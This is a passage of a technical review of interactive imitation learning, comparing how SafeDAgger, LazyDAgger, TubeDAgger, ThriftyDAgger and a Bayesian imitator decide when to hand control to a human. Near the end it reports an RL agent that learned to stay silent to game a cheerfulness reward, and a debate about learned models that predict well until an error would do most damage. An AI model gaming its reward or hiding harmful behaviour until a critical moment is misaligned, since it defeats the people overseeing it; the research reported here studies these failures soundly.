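LazyDAgger needed 9 more human actions than SafeDAgger but 32 fewer switches, so it takes less of the human's time if a switch lasts longer than 9/32, or 0.28, of an action (the cutoff latency). If a switch takes as long as one action, the total is 87 actions' worth of time for SafeDAgger and 64 for LazyDAgger. The difference is much larger per folded cloth, at about 44 for SafeDAgger and 8 for LazyDAgger.

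Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures came from reaching the limit of 15 actions. The person would begin a correction, the classifier would end it too soon, and the robot would go back to making slow progress. In the other three, SafeDAgger did not hand control to the person even though the robot's action was far from the person's. Both of LazyDAgger's failures were also missed handovers, which a better rule for returning control cannot prevent.

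The cloth experiment does not test the two-threshold rule, because the settings in the appendix make β_R equal to β_H. The robot also added no noise to the person's actions, so the improvement most likely came from checking the person's actual action before returning control.

### Tests with people

Hoque and colleagues later compared the two methods again while testing ThriftyDAgger. A person used a keyboard to teach a simulated robot arm to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. When the trained learners worked alone, SafeDAgger's succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts, no better than a cloned learner with a similar amount of extra demonstration, and LazyDAgger's succeeded in 48.

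When the trained learners could ask for help, the order reversed. SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and LazyDAgger in 11. In successful attempts, SafeDAgger asked about four times on average and LazyDAgger fewer than two. With only 20 attempts, some of the gap could be luck, but it fits the cloth results, where LazyDAgger's remaining failures all came from not asking for help when it was needed. A gate tuned to interrupt people less will probably also miss more of the moments when the learner needs help.

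In the same paper, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing this task while playing a card-matching game. SafeDAgger interrupted them an average of 22.1 times per session and the robots completed 3.0 tasks, compared with 10.0 interruptions and 5.1 completed tasks under LazyDAgger. People took almost as many actions under LazyDAgger (220 against 234), so it reduced interruptions mostly by grouping those actions into longer interventions. They also reported less frustration and mental load under LazyDAgger. These figures count only handovers to the person, while *LazyDAgger* also counts the return of control, so 10.0 interruptions correspond to about 20 of its context switches.

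### When disagreement is harmless and agreement is not

All three methods treat disagreement with the demonstrator as a sign of danger. Hoque and colleagues object that a large discrepancy may not matter while a gripper is moving through free space, whereas precision is critical when it is closing on an object. If the gate asks for help whenever the learner's movement differs from the demonstrator's by more than a centimetre, it will ask about a two-centimetre difference in open air, where the gripper can correct its course at any time, but not about a two-millimetre difference at the rim of a hole that makes the peg jam.

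The two cases differ in how much harm a mistake does even if the demonstrator takes over at once. This harm is u in DAgger's bound. A single threshold on discrepancy makes sense if the same amount of disagreement does about the same harm everywhere. That may be roughly true on a motorway with steady traffic, but it is false for most tasks that end with fitting one thing into another.

In SafeDAgger's racing tests, the learner controlled both the steering and the brake, but Zhang and Cho computed the discrepancy from the steering angle alone. A learner heading straight for a stationary car would count as safe if its steering angle matched the demonstrator's, even while the demonstrator was braking hard. Zhang and Cho note that other tasks could use other measures, but whoever chooses the measure must already know which differences are dangerous, which is what the classifier was supposed to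 learn.

Zhang and Cho make the assumption explicit in the conference version of the paper, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*. They compare the classifier to a value function, which estimates how much reward a policy will earn from a given state. The comparison holds if the reward is 1 for acting exactly like the demonstrator and 0 otherwise, so a harmless difference in style and a fatal error both earn 0.

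Disagreement can also be misleading when two actions are good. If the demonstrator would pass an obstacle on the left and the learner on the right, the discrepancy is large even though both may be safe. Menda and colleagues assume that the demonstrator mostly has one preferred action in each state, which rules out such cases.

EnsembleDAgger's variance test helps with chance agreement in unfamiliar states, but not with peg insertion. A demonstrator who inserts a hundred pegs visits the rim of the hole a hundred times, so the ensemble has plenty of data there and its variance is low. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem with "bottleneck" states, where the demonstrator must often pass close to danger to finish the task.

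Disagreement can still be a useful signal. It requires no record of past failures, which are expensive to collect with real cars, and AIM learns from it too. Cai and colleagues found that, at moments when the demonstrator braked suddenly or turned sharply, AIM's learner came to match the demonstrator sooner than EnsembleDAgger's or ThriftyDAgger's did. But they define critical moments by the size of the demonstrator's action, so creeping through a narrow gap with tiny corrections would not count.

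### TubeDAgger, which watches where the robot is

In the more recent *TubeDAgger*, Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) stop comparing actions. They reason that a learner can safely act differently from the demonstrator as long as it stays on a course the demonstrator might have taken.

Before training starts, their method records many runs by the demonstrator. For each time step t, it computes an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of possible states, that should contain the demonstrator's state with a chosen probability (80% in their main settings). Strung together over time, the ellipsoids form a reach-tube. The gate measures how far the current state s_t lies from the centre c_t, as a fraction of the radius r_t:

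‖A_t(s_t − c_t)‖ / r_t,

where the matrix A_t undoes the stretching. The demonstrator takes over when this fraction exceeds an upper threshold, such as 0.8, and gives control back when it falls below a lower one, such as 0.5. TubeDAgger thus keeps LazyDAgger's hysteresis, and its noise as well, but has no classifier to train.

The tests used simulated robots, with programs as demonstrators. The table gives the trained learner's median reward and the average number of context switches before the learner could do the task alone.

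| Task | Reward: LazyDAgger | Reward: EnsembleDAgger | Reward: TubeDAgger | Switches: LazyDAgger | Switches: EnsembleDAgger | Switches: TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8,013 | 8,066 | 7,740 | 242 | 220 | 187 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,197 | 10,790 | 9,135 | 536 | 109 | 84 |
| Double pendulum | 8,651 | 8,666 | 9,360 | 2,327 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,426 | 284 | 32 |

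TubeDAgger switched control less often than LazyDAgger on every task. Lemmel and colleagues say it earned the same reward, but on HalfCheetah its reward was about 10% lower. Its advantage over EnsembleDAgger was small on the two walking robots, though EnsembleDAgger used five times as many parameters. How much TubeDAgger reduced switching is uncertain because an appendix lists different counts for the same measure, such as 118 switches instead of 2,327 for LazyDAgger on the double pendulum.

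Lemmel and colleagues say the method needs no threshold tuning for each task if the tube is reasonably tight. Three of the four threshold pairs they tried gave similar results on Ant and on both pendulums. But with thresholds of 0.9 and 1, the reward on the single pendulum fell by about half, and the learner made almost no progress on HalfCheetah. The method turns into behavioural cloning if the tube is too narrow, because the demonstrator is in control nearly all the time, and training stops too early if the tube is too wide.

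The gate also needs a measure of the robot's progress through the task to pick the right ellipsoid. This is easy to get for a runner that starts from the same position every time. But if the gate measured progress by elapsed time, it would compare a car that had waited 40 seconds at a red light with a demonstrator who was already several streets ahead.

*Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model that scores task progress to decide when to hand over control, which is closer to how people decided to step in when Teegavarapu and colleagues observed them. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) returns to EnsembleDAgger's two tests and gives each an upper and a lower threshold. It mainly addresses what a robot should do when a sensor fails and there is nobody to ask. Each network in the ensemble receives a different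 random part of the sensor data, so a broken sensor affects only some of them. The robot then retrains the affected networks to match the ensemble's combined action.

TubeDAgger removes the false alarms caused by harmless differences, since the learner can move freely near the middle of the tube. It does not help when the peg is at the rim of the hole. The demonstrator goes there on every run, so the position lies well inside the tube, and the gate will let a clumsy learner continue. To catch that case, a gate needs some estimate of whether the learner will fail the task from its current state, and ThriftyDAgger adds one.

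## ThriftyDAgger, which asks in unfamiliar or risky states

Hoque and colleagues designed ThriftyDAgger for tasks with a difficult step in the middle, such as threading a ring over a cylinder. A learner may be familiar with such a step and still fail at it, so the gate uses two signals. Novelty measures how unfamiliar the current state is, and risk estimates the chance that the learner will fail to finish the task from that state. The learner asks the person to take over when either signal is high. The person sets a budget for how often the learner may ask, rather than choosing thresholds for the signals.

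### Novelty

ThriftyDAgger measures novelty much as EnsembleDAgger does, by the variance of the actions that an ensemble proposes. Its ensemble has five networks. In the ring task, an action has five components: three move the gripper, one rotates it, and one opens or closes it. The gate averages the variances of these components.

Averaging the variance across action components can hide a large disagreement about one of them. If the networks predict the same movement but differ on whether to release the ring, the novelty score is only a fifth of the gripper variance.

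### Risk

The risk signal comes from a separate network that estimates Q(s, a), the probability that the learner will reach the goal if it takes action a in state s and then carries on alone. Risk is then

risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, a_L),

where a_L is the action the learner intends to take. This is a different Q from those in EIL and AIM, where a high value was a bad sign. Here it means that success is likely.

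The network learns from recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Its training target is

- 1, if s is already a goal state, and
- γ Q(s′, π_L(s′)) otherwise,

where π_L is the learner's policy and γ is a discount factor of 0.9999. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target. Values near 1 therefore spread backwards from the goal, one step at a time. If the learner gets the ring on in half of its attempts from a certain position, the value there should settle near 0.5. The discount hardly matters, since it takes less than 2% off the value even over 175 steps, the longest episode allowed.

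The target uses the learner's action in the next state, even if the demonstrator was in control when the step was recorded. The network can therefore train on the demonstrator's steps and still estimate what would happen if the learner took over afterwards.

No target marks an attempt as a failure. When the ring is wedged against the cylinder, each state leads to a similar one, so the target is 0.9999 times the network's own current estimate. Updates therefore move the estimate only weakly towards the correct value, 0. Hoque and colleagues argue that the estimate need only be good enough to separate risky states from the rest. Their method for setting the handover threshold supports this, because it depends on how the states rank by risk, not on the exact probabilities.

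The ranking is reliable only near states that the network has trained on. In a state unlike any of them, the network extrapolates and may output a high chance of success that its training data doesn't support. ThriftyDAgger's novelty test calls the demonstrator in unfamiliar states regardless of the risk estimate, so the estimate affects the decision only in familiar states.

### The full rule

While the learner is in control, it hands over if

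novelty(s) > n_H or risk(s) > r_H.

While the demonstrator is in control, the learner gets control back only if

‖a_L − a_D‖² < d_R and risk(s) < r_R,

where a_D is the demonstrator's action. The risk threshold for return, r_R, is lower than r_H, which gives the gate the same kind of hysteresis as LazyDAgger's.

The second rule tests discrepancy instead of novelty. Hoque and colleagues reason that once the demonstrator is acting, the measured difference between the learner's and demonstrator's actions is a more precise sign of familiarity than the ensemble's variance. In the pendulum experiment by Menda and colleagues, however, the learner's action sometimes matched the demonstrator's by chance in dangerous states, which gives some reason to doubt this. ThriftyDAgger would return control to the learner in such a state if the risk estimate was also too low, and that estimate is least reliable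 in unfamiliar states.

### A budget in place of thresholds

ThriftyDAgger computes all four of its thresholds from data and a budget α, the proportion of time steps at which the learner should ask for help. In SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, someone has to choose the thresholds.

Suppose the learner has visited 1,000 states and α is 0.01. The algorithm sets r_H so that only the ten riskiest states lie above it, and n_H so that only the ten most novel states do. Each of these two thresholds is the (1 − α)-quantile of past scores. The return threshold r_R is the median risk, and d_R is the average discrepancy between the learner and the demonstrator over the states in which the demonstrator was in control. The algorithm recomputes all four thresholds after every episode.

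ThriftyDAgger applies the whole budget α to each signal separately, novelty and risk, so its gate can flag more states than the budget allows. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 past states, the gate will flag 1% of them if the ten riskiest are also the ten most novel, but 2% if the two lists don't overlap. Using a quantile of α/2 for each signal would keep the total to at most 1% of past states.

In the ring task, with α at 0.01, Hoque and colleagues report that novelty triggered handovers at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. They call both approximately within the budget, but the total is 1.94%, nearly double. Their appendix gives a lower rate of 1.4%, from 84 handovers in 5,847 steps under the learner's control. With the same budget, there were 27 handovers in 1,153 steps (2.3%) in a cable task and 153 in 5,804 (2.6%) in a block-stacking task. Both of these rates exceed even the 2% that separate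 1% limits on novelty and risk would allow. This is probably because the quantiles are computed from states the learner has already visited, and retraining after each episode leads it to different ones.

Limiting the number of requests also does not limit how long each takeover lasts. In the ring task, the person was in control for 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps (42%), with a request budget of 1%. When Cai and colleagues used a program as the demonstrator, it was in control for 21% of steps in their driving test and 27% in MiniGrid. Hoque and colleagues justify a request budget by pointing out that limiting switches also limits the burden if switching takes much longer than helping.

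Recomputing the thresholds has the same drawback as AIM's percentile rule, which is that some states always lie above the threshold. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) use a quantile to decide which states an expert should label, and warn that updating it keeps the rate of requests roughly constant when it should fall. They set their threshold once, at the start, and requests become rarer as labelled data accumulate. ThriftyDAgger may be less prone to a constant request rate because it pools all the learner's past states, and those from early episodes, when the learner performed poorly, can keep the threshold high.

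Someone who has agreed to a certain number of interruptions per shift may prefer a steady rate of requests to a burst at the beginning. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying α over time, lowering it at night, when fewer people are available, and after training.

### Threading the ring

In the main experiment, Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger on the simulated ring task, where they also compared SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. Every interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations, which contained 2,687 actions, and then ran for 10,000 steps. The simulation paused while waiting for the person. The behavioural cloning learner received 15 more demonstrations instead of interactive training.

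Hoque and colleagues also tested two versions of ThriftyDAgger, one without the novelty signal and one without the risk signal. The handovers and actions per episode in this table come from successful training episodes only.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Handovers per episode | Person's actions per episode | Person's actions in all 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24/100 | – | – | – | – |
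| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 3.89 | 19.8 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48/100 | 11/20 | 1.46 | 13.2 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 1.49 | 20.3 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 0.79 | 35.1 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 0.99 | 7.8 | 936 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 0.88 | 43.6 | 4,153 |

ThriftyDAgger's learner performed best without help, ahead even of HG-DAgger's, whose demonstrator chose when to step in. The gap between the two was 16 successes in 100 attempts, which would arise by chance only about one time in fifty if the learners were equally good. But the paper appears to report only one trained learner for each method, so the results don't show how much the ranking would change if the learners were trained again from scratch.

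Hoque and colleagues conclude that ThriftyDAgger's requests were at least as informative as the takeovers a person would choose. A simpler explanation may be that the learner had more to copy, since the last column shows that ThriftyDAgger collected 2.4 times as many of the person's actions as HG-DAgger. Quantity can't fully explain the result, because the version without novelty also collected more than HG-DAgger and did worse. Stopping each method after the same number of human actions would have tested timing more fairly.

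The comparison with the reduced versions has the same problem. Removing the risk signal cut the average takeover from about 49 actions to 11, because risk no longer had to fall below the median before the learner regained control. That learner therefore trained on far less data, and its 49 successes don't separate the value of the risk estimate from the value of longer takeovers.

The results with human help are better evidence about the two signals, because training was over by then. With help, the learner succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts without the risk signal, but in only 12 of 20 without the novelty signal. In this task, novelty was better at catching the moments when the learner needed a person, although the argument for ThriftyDAgger depends on some familiar states being dangerous. With 20 attempts each, the difference could partly be luck.

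### Cable and blocks

Hoque and colleagues then tested ThriftyDAgger on a real surgical robot, which had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, guided only by small camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps, ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10 of 15. A cloned learner, trained on the demonstrations alone, never succeeded. With help available, both interactive learners succeeded every time. The two methods used similar amounts of help in training, with 27 handovers and 347 human actions for ThriftyDAgger and 31 handovers and 301 human actions for HG-DAgger, so the amount of data explains less of the difference in success here. But a lead of two successes in 15 attempts is much too small to show that either gate is better. The experiment does show that a learner gate can work from images on a real robot.

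The appendix adds a harder simulated task, stacking one block on another when both start in random positions. HG-DAgger's learner succeeded in 56 of 100 attempts, ThriftyDAgger's in 52, LazyDAgger's in 40 and SafeDAgger's in 3. ThriftyDAgger used 4,196 human actions after the initial demonstrations, and HG-DAgger used 2,858. ThriftyDAgger thus did not outperform HG-DAgger as it had in the ring task, even with more data, but it still outperformed the other learner-gated methods. It succeeded in 31 attempts without its risk criterion and in 8 without its novelty criterion.

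### When fewer, longer takeovers cost less

ThriftyDAgger asks seldom but keeps the person busy for longer. Whether that saves the person time depends on the latency L, as it did for LazyDAgger, except that L now covers both switches and each handover counts once. For ThriftyDAgger in the ring task, the burden per successful episode is

0.88L + 43.6.

SafeDAgger's burden is 3.89L + 19.8, and ThriftyDAgger's is 0.88L + 43.6. The two are equal at L = (43.6 − 19.8) / (3.89 − 0.88) ≈ 8, and ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only when L is above that value. The table shows the same calculation for the other methods, and then for the total help each method used over all 10,000 training steps.

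| Compared with | Burden per successful episode | ThriftyDAgger is cheaper if L exceeds | Same comparison over all 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89L + 19.8 | 8 | 10 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49L + 20.3 | 38 | 61 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46L + 13.2 | 52 | never |

In the user study with the same simulated task, people spent about two seconds on each action. At that pace, 8 actions take about 16 seconds, 38 take about 76 seconds, and 52 take about 104 seconds. Someone who has to leave a half-written paragraph and find their place again might well lose that much time, but someone who only has to glance at another screen wouldn't.

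The last column differs because the first comparison leaves out failed episodes. Hoque and colleagues excluded them so that attempts that reached the time limit wouldn't inflate the counts, but the person still spends time on those episodes. Over all 10,000 steps, LazyDAgger made 82 requests and ThriftyDAgger made 84, and LazyDAgger needed less than a quarter as many human actions. By that count, ThriftyDAgger takes more of the person's time at any latency.

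LazyDAgger also finished the task only 37 times during training, against 76 for ThriftyDAgger. The total burden per finished task is lower for ThriftyDAgger once L exceeds about 25. This per-task figure is probably the most useful one for a warehouse that needs the work finished, whereas the total matters more to a laboratory that cares only about the final learner.

HG-DAgger's burden excludes the time the person spends watching, about 97 steps per successful episode. If watching for a step takes at least a quarter as much effort as controlling the robot for a step, ThriftyDAgger places less burden on the person at any latency.

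### Three robots and a card game

The ten-person study with three robots and a card game also included ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger. When a robot needed help, a chime sounded and the person switched screens. Requests that arrived together waited in a queue. Each person used every method for 350 steps, in random order. Participants didn't play the card game with HG-DAgger because they had to watch all three robots.

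| Method | Requests or takeovers | Person's actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Time spent driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 s |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 s |
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | 533 s |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 s |

This experiment is the best evidence for ThriftyDAgger. The robots completed 80% more tasks than with LazyDAgger, and people found 58% more pairs of cards. The gap in completed tasks, 4.1, was about twice the standard deviation among participants, so it is unlikely to be luck even with ten people. The result also doesn't depend on latency, because ThriftyDAgger needed fewer switches and fewer actions. Takeovers lasted 22 or 23 actions under both methods, whereas their lengths differed in the training experiment.

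Sessions with HG-DAgger also took longer, 793 seconds in total, partly because the computer had to draw three views at once. Participants had to pay attention throughout, and they found HG-DAgger more demanding and frustrating than ThriftyDAgger, which they rated about the same as LazyDAgger. They complained that SafeDAgger's robots kept asking for help in very similar states.

### Two good routes look like ignorance

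Other laboratories have reported less favourable results. In Cai and colleagues' driving test, for example, ThriftyDAgger did slightly worse than HG-DAgger. A more basic problem is that ensemble variance, like a test of disagreement with the demonstrator, can mislead when there are two good actions. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) describes a robot that can reach its goal by going either way around a circle. Where the routes divide, some networks may choose one and some the other, so the variance is high even though the training data cover that place thoroughly.

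If many familiar states have high variance, a quantile threshold rises, and ThriftyDAgger may also fail to ask for help in a truly unfamiliar state. Lee and colleagues suspect this is why it missed many failures in their tests. They trained learners to about a 50% success rate on simulated tasks, then recorded whether each gate would have asked for help during 100 attempts.

| Task | ThriftyDAgger asked in failed attempts | ThriftyDAgger asked in successful attempts |
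|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 95% | 79% |
| Pushing, one demonstrator | 100% | 98% |
| Pushing, two demonstrators with different routes | 58% | 34% |
| Plugging in a charger | 26% | 69% |

A useful gate would have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. With one demonstrator in the pushing task, ThriftyDAgger asked almost every time, so its requests carried almost no information. In the plugging task, it asked more often when the learner was going to succeed than when it was going to fail. In one attempt, the charger slipped in the gripper, a problem the risk signal should have caught, but the learner kept trying to plug it in and asked for help only after dropping it.

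Lee and colleagues also compared the final learners after each method had collected the same number of demonstrations. ThriftyDAgger's learner did worse than plain cloning in six of eight simulated settings, by between 2 and 10 percentage points. With 100 test attempts in each setting, any one of these gaps could be chance, but together they give little evidence that the requests improved the learner. Lee and colleagues' own method did better than both in all eight settings. It uses a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, and asks for help when the policy's training error on its own proposed action is unusually high. Having two good routes to choose from doesn't raise that error much, because the policy has learned both.

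*Reward-DAgger* repeated the comparison on a real robot arm, with a person as the demonstrator and a large pretrained model as the learner. The table gives success rates across 20 attempts, before and after two rounds of training.

| Task | Before | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger | Reward-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
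| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

Each attempt counts for five percentage points here, so most of the differences amount to a few attempts. They are less informative than the fact that ThriftyDAgger often handed control back to the demonstrator in attempts that were going well, especially in the first rounds.

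Neither comparison fully tests ThriftyDAgger. In both, once the learner had asked, the demonstrator stayed in control until the end of the episode, so the return rule never operated. Lee and colleagues also gave every method the same thresholds instead of a budget that adjusts to the states the learner visits. But the problem with two good routes affects the novelty signal itself, and neither a return rule nor a budget would remove it. After an experiment with real robots and human helpers, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) concede in *Fleet-DAgger* that a person may pick any of several equally good actions, so a learner's uncertainty about which one to copy doesn't necessarily mean that it needs a person.

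### What the risk signal has to see

According to *Physical AI*, ThriftyDAgger is only as effective as its two estimates are accurate. The risk estimate is harder to train because it requires a way to recognise success. A few lines of code can check whether a ring is on a cylinder, but a tidy room is harder to define, and some tasks have no end state. Fleet-DAgger adapted ThriftyDAgger to groups of robots but could run it in only one of its three simulated environments, because the other two involved walking and had no goal to reach. Fleet-DAgger's own method instead estimates the chance of an accident, such as a fall.

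The choice between the two kinds of risk matters even when a goal exists. A car that scrapes a parked van can still reach its goal, so a network trained only on arrivals would assign that manoeuvre a low risk. Designers can define success more strictly to exclude such failures, but they have to anticipate them first.

The network also needs examples of the learner failing. If a person stepped in before every mistake, nearly all the recorded episodes would end at the goal, and the network would have few failures to learn from. Hoque and colleagues therefore ran ten extra episodes every 2,000 steps, letting the learner act alone in each. On the surgical robot, they ran five every 500 steps. Dropping a cable is harmless, but collecting such data with a half-trained car in traffic would be too dangerous.

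Reward-DAgger avoids this requirement because its progress model is already trained on many other tasks. Its gate calls the person when the progress score drops sharply or stops rising, and it needs no retraining as the learner changes. But it reacts only after something has begun to go wrong, so a robot may keep missing its grasp for several seconds before the gate responds. ThriftyDAgger can ask for help before the ring jams, but only if earlier versions of the learner have already jammed it while running unassisted.

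## A Bayesian imitator with proven limits on harm and on queries

ThriftyDAgger learns its risk estimate from failed attempts, so it needs a task that can be restarted. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies a learner that gets only one attempt, with no resets even for training, and starts with no examples of the demonstrator's behaviour. One example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client after a bad message, and no simulation covers everything a client might want. Cohen and colleagues prove that such a learner can still learn to imitate the demonstrator while asking for help less and less often.

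### The rule

The learner starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability for every available action, based on everything that has happened so far. The list may be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning its items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, it could contain every computer program that runs within a certain time limit. Each model has a starting weight, called its prior, and the priors add up to 1.

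Every step then goes as follows:

1. **Update the weights.** After the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learner's own actions leave the weights unchanged.
2. **Keep the credible models.** The learner ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
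3. **Take the lowest probability.** The learner gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
4. **Ask with what is left over.** These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the chance that the learner lets the demonstrator choose the action.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.1. The third model would need a weight of at least 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, so the learner keeps only the top two. With α at 0.05, it keeps the third as well. A smaller α therefore makes the learner more cautious, because it takes each minimum over more models.

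The table shows the last two steps when the learner has kept two models and must choose between left and right.

| Left/right probabilities in the two models | Lowest for left | Lowest for right | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7/0.3 and 0.6/0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/0 and 0/1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Ignorance and randomness

The two models average to 50/50 in both the middle and bottom rows, but for different reasons. In the middle row, both models predict that the demonstrator goes left half the time, perhaps because the routes are equally good, so asking would reveal only which way the demonstrator happens to go this time. In the bottom row, the demonstrator always goes the same way but the learner doesn't know which, so one answer is enough to find out.

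ThriftyDAgger's ensemble cannot make this distinction because each network outputs a single action. Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities that each model predicts.

A demonstrator's randomness still slows learning. In the top row, both models allow either action, yet the learner asks one time in ten. It takes many observations to tell whether a demonstrator chooses an action 60% or 70% of the time, and the learner keeps asking in the meantime.

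Taking the minimum also protects against actions the demonstrator would never take. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models. If a mistaken model with a weight of 0.1 gives a disastrous action a probability of 0.1, and the others give it 0, the average is 0.01 and the minimum is 0. At 0.01 per step, the averaging imitator would have a 63% chance of taking the action within 100 steps.

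In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show how further training can exploit such small probabilities. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarding it when the student replied cheerfully and limiting how far it could depart from a language model's predictions. The agent learned to say nothing for much of the conversation, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would go like that, but the language model had given silence enough probability for the agent to learn this behavior within the limit.

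### What the theorems guarantee

The proofs depend on w, the prior weight of the model that correctly describes the demonstrator. The probability that the learner keeps this model forever is at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a hundred million, that probability is at least 99%.

The limit on queries concerns q, the chance of asking at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of q³ over all time is at most

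s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of available actions. Since the sum is finite, q must shrink towards zero. It need not shrink fast enough for the questions to stop. If q were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the learner would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop entirely.

The limit on harm follows from the minimum. As long as the learner keeps the correct model, its own probability of taking an action is never higher than the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator would take a bad action 1% of the time, and the learner asks 10% of the time. The probability of that action is then at most 1% + (10% × 1%) = 1.1%. In general, if the learner asks with probability q, the probability of an action at each step is at most 1 + q times the demonstrator's.

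These factors multiply over a run. A hundred steps with q at 0.1 give a combined factor of about 14,000, so the safety result depends on queries becoming rare. Cohen and colleagues combine the two results into an upper bound on the probability of any event, however bad. The bound is lower for events that would be less likely with the demonstrator in control throughout. DAgger has no comparable guarantee because its bound caps the cost of each step at 1, so a death cannot be counted as much worse than a scratched bumper.

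The ceiling is very loose, however. For a run of T steps, it can fall below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than e^(−(T²s)^(1/3)). With two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.01 and only 100 steps, that probability would have to be less than about 1 in 10^4,600. In practice, the guarantee is useful for things the demonstrator would never do, because the learner won't do them either, provided that it keeps the correct model.

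The ceiling also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose the earlier actions. A client who becomes less friendly after learning that software wrote the last email breaks this condition. So does a demonstrator who gets careless as requests become less frequent.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. At each step, either one client needs a recommendation or nobody does. A recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent.

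A client quits once the recommendations they receive fit some other pattern of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. If a client always wants a Michelin star, a single recommendation of a restaurant without one is enough to make them quit.

With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the learner queried the agent about 487 times per run of 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. That is 1.5% of all steps, but clients need a recommendation in only three steps out of eight. The learner therefore asked for about 4% of the recommendations, which still saved the agent a lot of time.

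In one run, after 1,000 steps, the probability of a particular recommendation for the second client ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the kept models. The most credible model assigned it 0.22, but the learner cautiously used the lowest value, 0.11.

The theorems do not explain this good result. If all the models start with equal weight, the proven limit on the sum of q³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length anyway. The example suggests that the rule can work far better than its guarantees, but it is an easy case because the correct model is on the list and the clients' tastes never change.

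### What the proofs assume

The main assumption is that the list contains an exact model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic for a real person. They find it plausible that a close approximation would be enough if it also made bad events unlikely, but they do not prove this.

Someone must also choose α, which should be well below w. Nobody knows w in advance, and the paper gives no general way to estimate it. Setting α too high risks dropping the correct model, while each tenfold reduction in α raises the limit on queries a thousandfold. Letting the demonstrator act alone before the learner starts can help by raising the correct model's weight, especially when many wrong models make early mistakes.

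Wrong models are harder to remove when they match the demonstrator at almost every step. Michael Cohen presented the work in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). In reply, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a worst case in which removing N wrong models takes about N queries. For example, 999 wrong models might each differ from the demonstrator at just one step, with a different step for each model. The imitator then has to query the demonstrator at each of those steps, and each answer removes one model.

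Cohen called this situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world, where a single observation would normally rule out a large share of the wrong models. Christiano was more worried about models that predict well until a moment when an error would do the most damage. If one such model took 100 fewer bits to write down than the correct model, around 2¹⁰⁰ others could also rank above the correct one. Neither could settle how likely that is. The likelihood depends on which models are on the list, and nobody can check it for a list of all programs.

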